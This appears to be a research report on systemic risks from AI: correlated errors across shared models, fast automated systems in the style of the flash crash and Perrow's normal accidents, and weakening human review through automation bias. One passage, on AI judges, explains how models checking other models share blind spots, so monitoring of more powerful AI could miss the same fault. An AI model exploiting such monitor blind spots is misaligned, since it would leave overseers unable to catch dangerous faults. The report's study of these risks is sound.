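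AI models can make the same mistake without copying one another, because their makers trained them on similar data. Hiding traders' choices from one another would prevent a chain of imitation, but it would not prevent this kind of error. The herding models are therefore an incomplete guide to AI, and Wagner's model of banks that hold the same investments is a closer match.

Real investors have also herded less than the theory might suggest. Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied 769 American pension funds in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices* (1992) and found little herding in the shares of large companies and somewhat more in those of small ones. This supports the worry about AI, because it suggests that the investors AI would replace are fairly diverse. But it also shows that a plausible theory of herding can overstate how common it is.

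The best historical parallel may be August 2007, when several hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost heavily within a few days while the wider market moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) that one large fund had sold quickly and pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. If they were right, rival firms' mathematical models had become similar enough to fail together.

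### Exclusion from jobs and loans

Some critics of monoculture worry more about unfairness than about crashes. If every employer uses the same algorithm and it ranks an applicant low, that person may not get an interview anywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Good recruiters would also agree in rejecting unsuitable people, though, so random ranking isn't a fair comparison.

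In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan's earlier work with Kleinberg helped start the debate. Their main argument is that an interview is worth little unless it leads to a job, and the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because once the first firm hires the top candidate, the next has to hire somebody else.

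Hedden and Raghavan use an example to respond to the concern that a single algorithm is more likely to shut out a particular person. Two firms, one after the other, each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. They assume that every possible ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

- If the firms use the same ranking, there are six possibilities. C misses out in the two that put C last, so the chance is one in three.
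- If the firms use separate rankings, there are 36 combinations. C misses out if the firm that hires first puts A on top and the other prefers B to C, which happens in six combinations. C also misses out if the firm that hires first puts B on top and the other prefers A to C, which happens in six more. Twelve out of 36 is again one in three.

C can therefore lose out under separate rankings even if neither ranks C last. The example assumes that nobody knows anything about how the algorithms treat C. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every algorithm a firm might use ranks some group last, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude the group it ranks last, while separate algorithms might not. If no algorithm is that extreme, separate algorithms can be more exclusionary than a shared one.

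Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that separate algorithms gather more information and give a larger number of unfamiliar candidates a chance to show what they can do. They reply that a single algorithm could combine the judgements of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a common algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, followed closely by separate algorithms and less closely by an ordinary common algorithm. However, the simulations assume that the firms' errors are independent, which they themselves call implausible.

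Tests of actual AI models show how much that assumption matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, even though for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

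The fixed-number argument works well for jobs and university places but is less convincing for loans. Hedden and Raghavan say that lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend, but a bank can also hold on to its money or buy government bonds. If every bank's algorithm became too cautious about small businesses at once, banks might make fewer loans overall. This resembles a case they set aside, in which each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed mark. In that case, separate algorithms do lead to more hiring.

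This argument doesn't apply to simultaneous failures, because it depends on competition in which rejecting one candidate leaves the job for another. A crash in one hospital doesn't prevent a crash in another. Hedden and Raghavan limit their conclusions to settings that resemble hiring, and they leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

Their reasoning does expose a gap in the warning about crashes. Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of a computer failure on any day. If their systems are separate, about one hospital fails on a typical day, but if the systems are identical, all 100 fail together on about one day in 100. Both cases average one failure a day, so identical systems are worse only if 100 failures on one day do more harm than 100 failures spread over many days.

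Hospital failures are very likely to do more harm when they happen at the same time, because other hospitals can take the patients of one that fails, but not if they have all failed. For programs that recommend films, the timing hardly matters. A shared system may also fail less often than separate ones would have, which could outweigh the extra harm. The warning about shared systems therefore depends on a further premise, that the organizations serve as each other's backups or that the harm grows faster than the number of failures for some other reason.

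### Two failures of shared software

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The crashes hit airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of 5.4 billion dollars.

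The CrowdStrike outage did not involve language models, but it supports the premise that organizations rely on one another's systems to keep working. It also shows that market share is a poor guide to danger. The failure of a small proportion of the world's computers disrupted services worldwide because important organizations had bought the same product. Computers running macOS or Linux kept working. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

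The PHP flaws of October 2026 had a much wider reach but did less harm in their first days. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). On 21 October PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word of the flaws got out early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

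Systems that share a flaw therefore don't always fail together. CrowdStrike's customers had no warning, and the faulty update reached them all at nearly the same time. Website owners had a chance to install a fix or restrict access before attackers reached them, and the same fix worked for everyone. A common component exposes many systems to the same fault, but it can also concentrate the effort to find and repair faults, which helps only if there is time to act.

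AI could change this balance in either direction. The kinds of model that helped researchers find the PHP flaws could also help attackers find others. Companies usually can't correct an AI model's bad judgement with a small patch, because no single faulty line of code causes it.

### The verdict on the claim and its rank

Research strengthens the claim that AI models fail together more often than independent systems would. Studies using different models and different baselines for chance support it, and finance offers a theory and a plausible precedent. Research supports only a narrower version of the wider claim that adopting similar AI will make large failures more likely than they are today. That version applies where organizations back each other up, and where AI's shared errors are worse than those of the people or software it replaces. Where the number of jobs is fixed, research nearly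 overturns the claim that monoculture leaves more people without jobs.

If a study of a real market found a higher floor for AI traders than for human traders, it would remove the biggest doubt. The wider claim would narrow further if models' errors became less similar as organizations adapted the models to their own work.

How high the risk should rank depends partly on what regulators are already doing, and financial regulators have noticed it. The Canadian Securities Administrators warned in their 2025 systemic risk report that heavy reliance on a few AI models could make markets more volatile and trading harder, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*. In Europe, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI might create systemic risk. It was written on behalf of scientific advisers to the European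 Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. The advisers want a measured response, which might include changes to the rules that keep financial firms sound, according to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025).

Measurement lags far behind. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most collected data on how firms use AI, but few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together, and few asked firms to rank the danger of herding against other dangers. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Ross and colleagues wrote in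 September 2026 that no current audit would detect a model that added heavily to the shared floor.

Researchers therefore discuss this problem more than they measure it. Another general warning about herding in finance would add little, but few researchers have measured shared errors in trading, medicine or welfare decisions. European law doesn't fill the gap. Hacker and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whereas decades of research on finance attribute systemic risk to how the parts of a system interact. Several smaller models with the same weakness could all fall below the threshold.

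The size of the harm is a reason to rank correlated failures lower. The Financial Stability Board found that financial firms seemed to make limited use of generative AI for critical work in 2025, though use has probably grown since. Markets recovered after August 2007, and businesses recovered from the CrowdStrike outage. None of this research shows that a correlated failure would permanently damage civilization. People who care mainly about existential catastrophe therefore have reason to rank it below risks that could be irreversible, but people who also count severe, temporary disasters have reason to rank it higher.

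AI developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, which could change that ranking. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined 319 cases in which a majority of AI judges was wrong. In 150 of them, removing one group of judges with similar errors made the majority right. If AI comes to supervise more powerful AI, shared blind spots could cause every check to miss the same dangerous fault. This gives AI safety researchers a stronger reason than the stock market does to study correlated errors.

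### Whether buying from several providers helps

Buying from several providers protects well against a broken update or an outage at one company, but less well against shared errors of judgement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the choice of programming language or instructions.

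Ross and colleagues show mathematically why the benefit runs out. They divide a model's leftover behaviour into a part it shares with others of its family, a part it shares with every trader in the same situation, and its own random variation. In an invented example, these account for 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance. If a very large number of traders all use one family of models, the variance of their average behaviour cannot fall below 50 percent of a single trader's. Dividing the traders equally among five unrelated families cuts the family part from 30 percent to 6, which lowers this floor to 26 percent. Adding more families could not lower it below 20 percent, the part that every trader shares. Real families overlap, so the actual gain would be smaller.

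A brand name is also a poor guide to whether models make different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that choosing AI judges from different families didn't reliably make their errors more varied. Two versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point for training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same group. Buyers would do better to test models on their own work and choose a pair that seldom fails on the same cases.

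Correcting some blind spots requires different data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group of qualified people who happen to be missing from a training set. If the group makes up one person in 1,000 and the set contains 1,000 people chosen at random, there is a 37 percent chance that the set includes none of them. Every model trained on a set without them might then reject every member of the group. Training more models on the same set would not change the 37 percent chance, but a set of about 4,600 people would cut it to 1 percent.

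A second provider is worth paying for where an outage would be dangerous, provided the two don't depend on the same cloud company or source of information. To guard against a false story that reaches every model, organizations need separate sources of information, or staff who can check the story without AI. Each organization also has a reason to buy the best model available and leave it to others to use different ones, so regulators may have to require some diversity. They could begin by making sure their own lists of approved models don't steer everyone to the same few.

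## Automated systems that act faster than people can intervene

Staff who check an AI model's output cannot prevent harm that happens before they look. When machines respond to one another within seconds, an error in one can cause errors in others before anyone notices. This could happen even if people had adopted the machines slowly and the machines shared no flaw.

The American trading firm Knight Capital failed in roughly this way. On 1 August 2012, dormant code in its trading system started up unexpectedly and sent millions of mistaken orders to the market. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes (Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*), and a competitor soon bought it.

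Fast automated systems cause a disaster only if they also act on each other's output in ways that people can't quickly understand, automatic safeguards fail, and the damage is large and hard to reverse.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified systems by two properties.

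- Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in unplanned sequences, which operators can't see or can't immediately understand. In a linear system, by contrast, the sequences are familiar and visible.
- Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure.

Complexity keeps operators from knowing what has gone wrong, and tight coupling lets the failure spread while they try to find out. Perrow called an accident in a system with both properties "normal" because it follows from how the system works, however skilled its operators are. Such accidents can still be rare.

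Perrow also thought nobody could manage such a system safely for long. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) explains that tight coupling calls for central control, so that everyone follows the prescribed steps without delay, while complexity calls for decentralized control, so that the people closest to the trouble can work out what to do. Perrow believed an organization couldn't have both at once.

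More safety devices wouldn't necessarily help. Each device is another part that can fail or affect other parts unexpectedly, and it can make people overconfident. A backup may also fail under the same conditions as the part it backs up. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber O-ring behind the first in each joint of its booster rockets, but cold weather weakened both, and the shuttle broke apart in 1986. Perrow concluded that the United States should close all its nuclear plants.

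### Two uses of AI on Perrow's grid

The table places two uses of AI beside some of Perrow's own examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants, Uber's self-driving test car |
| Loose coupling | Post offices, a program that selects patients for extra care | Universities |

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 was complex and tightly coupled. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognized an emergency. A function that Uber's engineers had added to prevent needless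 hard braking then delayed any emergency action by one second. A car at 39 miles per hour travels about 17 metres in that time. The alarm reached the person in the driver's seat 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The delay illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices. Engineers added it to deal with false alarms, which are dangerous on a busy road, but in a true emergency it used up most of the remaining time.

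The patient-selection program described in *Unsafe at any AUC* belongs in the opposite corner. It helped American health-care providers choose which high-risk patients should get extra care, and it used past spending to measure how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it.

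That program didn't require anyone to act within seconds. Staff could have compared its scores with medical records at any time, and a circuit breaker would not have helped the patients. The warning about speed therefore doesn't apply to some harmful uses of AI.

A program's position on the grid can change, though. If a hospital let the same scores trigger bookings and prescriptions through other programs, people would have less time to catch a mistake. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Viewpoint*, expect this to happen widely as AI systems spread and begin to interact directly. They think AI will eventually cause a normal accident.

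### Organizations that seldom fail

Researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion in the 1980s. They studied high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed five habits these organizations share. Staff look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, keep a close eye on daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most take charge in a crisis, regardless of rank.

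These researchers had an answer to Perrow's problem of control. Leaders can set the training and rules centrally, then leave decisions to people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations.

This evidence is limited because the researchers chose organizations with good safety records, and others may have had the same habits and failed anyway. Min and Borch also point out that most of the organizations were public bodies with few or no competitors, so they weren't under pressure to give up safety for profit. Most companies that build or use AI do face that pressure.

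Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the safety of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to *High reliability organizations*, Sagan described the optimists as believing that well-designed organizations can make up for the failings of individuals, so nobody has to be perfectly rational. Nuclear weapons seemed to support this view, because the armed forces had money, discipline and many layers of backup, and no accidental nuclear war had happened.

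Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

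Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better, partly because organizations had often hidden or explained away their near misses instead of learning from them. But the optimists can reply that the worst never happened. The Volk Field case also shows how much even a short delay can matter, since it gave the officer time to reach the runway. A program that launched the aircraft within a second of the alarm would have left no time to intervene.

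Neither theory is easy to refute. Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins have complained that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst who already knows about an accident can find both in the system. If a nuclear plant runs safely, a follower of Perrow can say that its accident is still to come. A safe record does little to settle this, because a system with a 1 percent chance of an accident each year has about a 60 percent chance of running for 50 years without one. The prediction by Bianchi and colleagues has the same problem because it has no date. The optimists can likewise say after any accident that the organization wasn't highly reliable.

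Even people who use Perrow's theory disagree about what it covers. Several researchers applied it to the financial crisis of 2008, but Perrow rejected this and blamed wrongdoing by financiers. Haavik notes that the dispute between the schools has gone on for decades with little progress. A fairer test would have people rate the complexity and coupling of many systems without knowing their accident records, then compare the ratings with the records.

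### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. About a trillion dollars of market value disappeared, most of it in under five minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length and analyses every trade in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

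- At 2:32 p.m., with the market already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program aimed to account for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however short the time.
- At first, high-frequency traders and others bought the contracts. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell very fast and seldom hold anything for long. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market.
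- As buyers became scarce, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded about 27,000 in some 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
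- When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.
- Many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40, and some shares sold for a penny.
- By 3:08 most prices had returned to about where they had been.

The fund's program made matters worse because it set its sales by trading volume, as if high volume meant plenty of buyers. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times in a minute, the volume is 10,000, and a program set to sell 9 percent of volume sells 900 more, even though nobody new wants to keep any.

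The safeguard that ended the fall was also automatic. It paused trading when a chain of sell orders was about to push the price beyond a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the new price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing back buyers, but the company has an interest in saying so, and a single crash can't prove the claim.

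But the timing supports CME Group. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. Its program sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, much faster than before, while the price was rising. So the size of the sale can't fully explain the crash. The market also lacked buyers for a short time, and a pause is a suitable remedy for that.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the high-frequency traders whom people had quickly blamed for the fall in prices, comparing 6 May with the three days before it. They identified the 16 most active high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000 accounts. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their holdings and price changes stayed much the same while prices fell, though they did sell about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as the price dropped further.

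This finding shows that they behaved as usual, but not that they were harmless. A program that sells its holdings within seconds may do no damage in a calm market but a lot when nobody is buying. This fits Perrow's view that a system can fail while its parts work normally.

### What happened inside trading firms

Min and Borch examined whether the two schools could explain automated trading. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mainly trading firms, banks and hedge funds. They also studied one London firm, Tyler Capital, in detail. It had about 50 staff and relied on a machine-learning system to devise its trading strategies. Min and Borch spoke to 18 people there, visited three times, and read 324 pages of internal documents.

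In February 2017 the firm had an accident that would have interested Perrow. Its network provider had laid two cables under the Atlantic, far apart so that one could replace the other, but a ship dragging its anchor cut both. The trading system, on a server beside the exchange in Illinois, kept trading, but staff in London could no longer monitor it properly. They tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it wasn't good enough, and used a kill switch to withdraw from the market. They later checked every order and investigated the incident.

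Tyler Capital behaved much like a high-reliability organization. Other firms would routinely use a kill switch when they were losing a lot of money, but Tyler Capital used one when it had only lost its view of the system. The decision still took almost 30 minutes, and Knight Capital had collapsed in 45. Min and Borch think a more critical failure would have brought a faster response, but they still conclude that firms need automatic controls to back up good staff habits when programs react in millionths of a second.

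In 2018 the firm also hired a law firm to help simulate a catastrophic failure and the regulators' questions that would follow. Its engineers had to loosen some of the trading system's controls to make the failure happen, but the exercise still led them to strengthen some monitoring procedures.

Min and Borch's most important finding is that careful firms can make a market less stable. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public data on several shares arrived more than 20 seconds late on average. Many firms' programs compared this data with a faster source and stopped trading when the two didn't match. Each firm was right to distrust the data, but their withdrawal left even fewer buyers. According to the official report, these stoppages didn't play a dominant part in the crash, but some later researchers consider the data problem critical.

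Stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price falls to a set level, have a similar effect. Suppose one firm's order sells at $95 and pushes the price down to $93. That triggers another firm's order at $93, which pushes the price lower. Because the orders stay hidden until they take effect, neither firm can foresee the chain of sales.

Both schools therefore explain part of what happens, and both tend to treat an organization in isolation. However, the study illustrates the theories better than it tests them. Min and Borch didn't compare accident rates between firms with good habits and firms without them. Tyler Capital had gone further than most firms and hoped to set an example for the industry, so it isn't representative. The people interviewed also had reasons to present their firms well, though Min and Borch reduced this problem by checking interviews against documents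 and their own observations.

### Hazards that people already knew about

Perrow's theory suggests that operators are helpless because they can't foresee how a system's parts will interact. Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026) that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters and failed to act on them. Engineers had warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their warning. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later, losses linked to higher rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

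Kroll and his co-authors group the causes into six lessons that organizations have failed to learn. Organizations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, rush, discourage people from reporting bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave users or operators to take the blame. Kroll and his co-authors see the same habits at AI companies, for example when a company treats a good score on a safety test as proof that a product is safe to use.

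Writing about the crash of an Uber self-driving car, Macrae reports that the company's test drivers regularly met pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, yet the software wasn't designed to predict where such people were going. The company had no formal safety plan, and staff who saw a danger had no power to halt the tests.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Large organizations receive many warnings, and most come to nothing. After a disaster, investigators look for the warning that came true and find it. To show that ignoring warnings causes disasters, researchers would also need to count the warnings that organizations ignored without harm, but Kroll and his co-authors present only a selection of disasters. They do acknowledge that an absence of accidents doesn't prove that a system is safe.

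They also accept part of Perrow's case. One of their six lessons is that correctly working parts can combine to cause a disaster, and they use Chernobyl as an example of both this and rushing. Both explanations can be true of the same accident, because people may know that a reactor has a design flaw without knowing which sequence of events will expose it.

### Slower machines or organizations that listen

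On Perrow's view, people should make dangerous systems slower, simpler and more loosely coupled, or do without them. Kroll and his co-authors argue that organizations could prevent many of the same accidents by acting on warnings. Which approach is better depends largely on how long a hazard is visible before it does harm. Uber had months to learn from its test drivers about pedestrians. Once the car was 1.2 seconds from Herzberg, only a machine could have acted in time. But people have to decide in advance what that machine should do, so fast safeguards also depend on an organization that acts on warnings.

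Letting staff speak up isn't enough. In experiments on teams, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when colleagues saw the criticism as a formality. Kroll and his co-authors prefer organizations to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. Their model is site reliability engineering, the practice that large technology companies use to keep their services running. A company might promise that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. Once those minutes are used up, engineers delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so brings a burden, such as having to write up what went wrong.

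Circuit breakers apply the same idea over seconds instead of weeks. People set the rule calmly, and a machine carries it out. They are useful only where stopping is safe. A stock market can halt for five minutes without much harm, but Uber's one-second delay left a car driving straight on at 39 miles per hour. Anyone adding a delay to an AI system should first work out what will happen around the system during that delay.

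When individual firms stop trading, prices can fall further, whereas a pause for everyone gives buyers time to return. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Much regulation still concentrates on individual firms. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticizes rules that make each firm test its own programs and install its own emergency stops, for treating the market's stability as simply the sum of its firms' good conduct.

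The length and trigger of a trading pause are hard to get right. A committee that advised American regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market reached that limit. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule.

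Slack is more expensive than a pause but less likely to backfire. In a market, it could mean that firms trade with less borrowed money, or that market makers (firms that agree to keep offering to buy and sell) must keep doing so when prices fall. Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half a normal trading day. A stricter duty would cost these firms money in a crisis and conflict with their need for a kill switch, so regulators would have to specify when each takes priority.

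Perrow's doubts about safety devices apply to all these measures. Kroll and his co-authors follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that a new control helps if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better because it reduces both risk and complexity. If the fund's program in 2010 had stopped selling below a certain price, the pause might not have been necessary.

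The research therefore supports automatic pauses where everyone can safely stop at the same time, and building in slack where they can't. It gives little support to delays for their own sake, or to relying on vigilant staff once a fast failure has begun.

### How far the warning holds

Research strengthens the claim that errors can spread faster than people can intervene when machines react to one another within seconds. Knight Capital and the flash crash are clear examples. The research narrows the broader claim that fast AI will cause disasters to uses that are complex and tightly coupled, have no safe way to stop automatically, and can do damage that people can't easily undo. It leaves Perrow's claim that major accidents are practically unavoidable in such systems unchanged. His theory sets no limit on how long an accident might take to happen, so neither a few accidents nor a decade without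 one is much evidence about whether it is right.

The wider claim would be stronger if AI systems that independent raters judged complex and tightly coupled later had accidents more often than other AI systems. It would be even narrower if automatic safeguards kept stopping failures in several industries, as the pause did in 2010.

Automated trading should rank lower as a priority than its fame suggests. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* points out that markets have recovered from flash crashes within minutes, and that ordinary crises such as that of 2008 are far more troubling. People soon recognized the flash crashes as malfunctions, not bad news about the economy. *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance* argues instead that even very short crashes can drive investors away and so deprive companies of capital. But studies cited by Min and Borch found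 an average of about fourteen small flash crashes per trading day, and most go largely unnoticed, which suggests that markets can absorb many of them. Regulators have also worked on the problem since 2010, so one more researcher would probably add little.

This priority ranks higher where the damage can't be reversed. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades after the flash crash, but a missile strike can't be undone. Min and Borch quote Paul Scharre, a specialist in automated warfare, who argues that fully autonomous weapons would have to be highly reliable without any people present, and that no such system has ever existed. People who worry mainly about permanent catastrophe therefore have much more reason to study fast automated systems in weapons than in stock markets.

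## Human review as more decisions are delegated

Many decisions aren't tightly coupled to anything else, so a person has time to check a machine's recommendation before acting on it. A doctor can look at a scan again, and a welfare officer can open the file behind a score. Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on this review to stop AI's mistakes from doing harm. People who worry about delegation warn that this safeguard will fail gradually, without anyone choosing to give it up.

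The warning has two premises.

1. People are quickly handing decisions over to AI, including decisions with serious consequences.
2. Human review gets weaker as they do so.

Either premise could be true without the other. If people delegated quickly but reviewers stayed alert, people would keep control of far more decisions than they could make themselves. Organizations would have years to notice and improve poor review if AI spread slowly. The second premise is also a claim about change, and proof that reviewers miss errors today doesn't show that they will miss more later.

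### Bainbridge on operators who watch machines

The classic argument for the second premise comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

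Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the expert may perform like the novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

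Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who may then have no way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

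Bainbridge drew on other people's studies of process control and aviation, and a radiologist who examines a new scan every few minutes isn't much like an operator watching a steady dial. But her point about fading skill has some recent support from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in who came to the clinics could explain part of the fall.

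Engineers have known about these problems for four decades without solving them. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a later paper that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes them as still unresolved.

### Automation bias

Reviewers may also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched 13,821 papers and found 74 relevant studies, mostly from aviation and health care. Their often-quoted result is that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

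That figure comes from four of the 74 studies, all from 2009 or earlier. Goddard calls the calculation "small, indicative" in a doctoral thesis that gives the numbers behind it. Three of the studies tested how people read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and the fourth tested whether nurses spotted errors in medication orders. Across the four studies, people made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent) with the faulty computer output and in 172 of 407 cases (42 percent) without it. Most of the people who agreed with the computer's mistake would therefore probably have made a mistake anyway. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase ran from 11 to 44 percent.

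A cleaner measure is how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the computer. In four other studies that Goddard describes, this happened in 6 to 11 percent of cases. The computers could still improve accuracy overall. In one of these studies, clinicians got 29 percent of answers right before using the system and 50 percent afterwards, even though they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7 percent of all cases. That was about a quarter of the answers they had right at first, but they corrected many more that were wrong.

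Research in radiology has found stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

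| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

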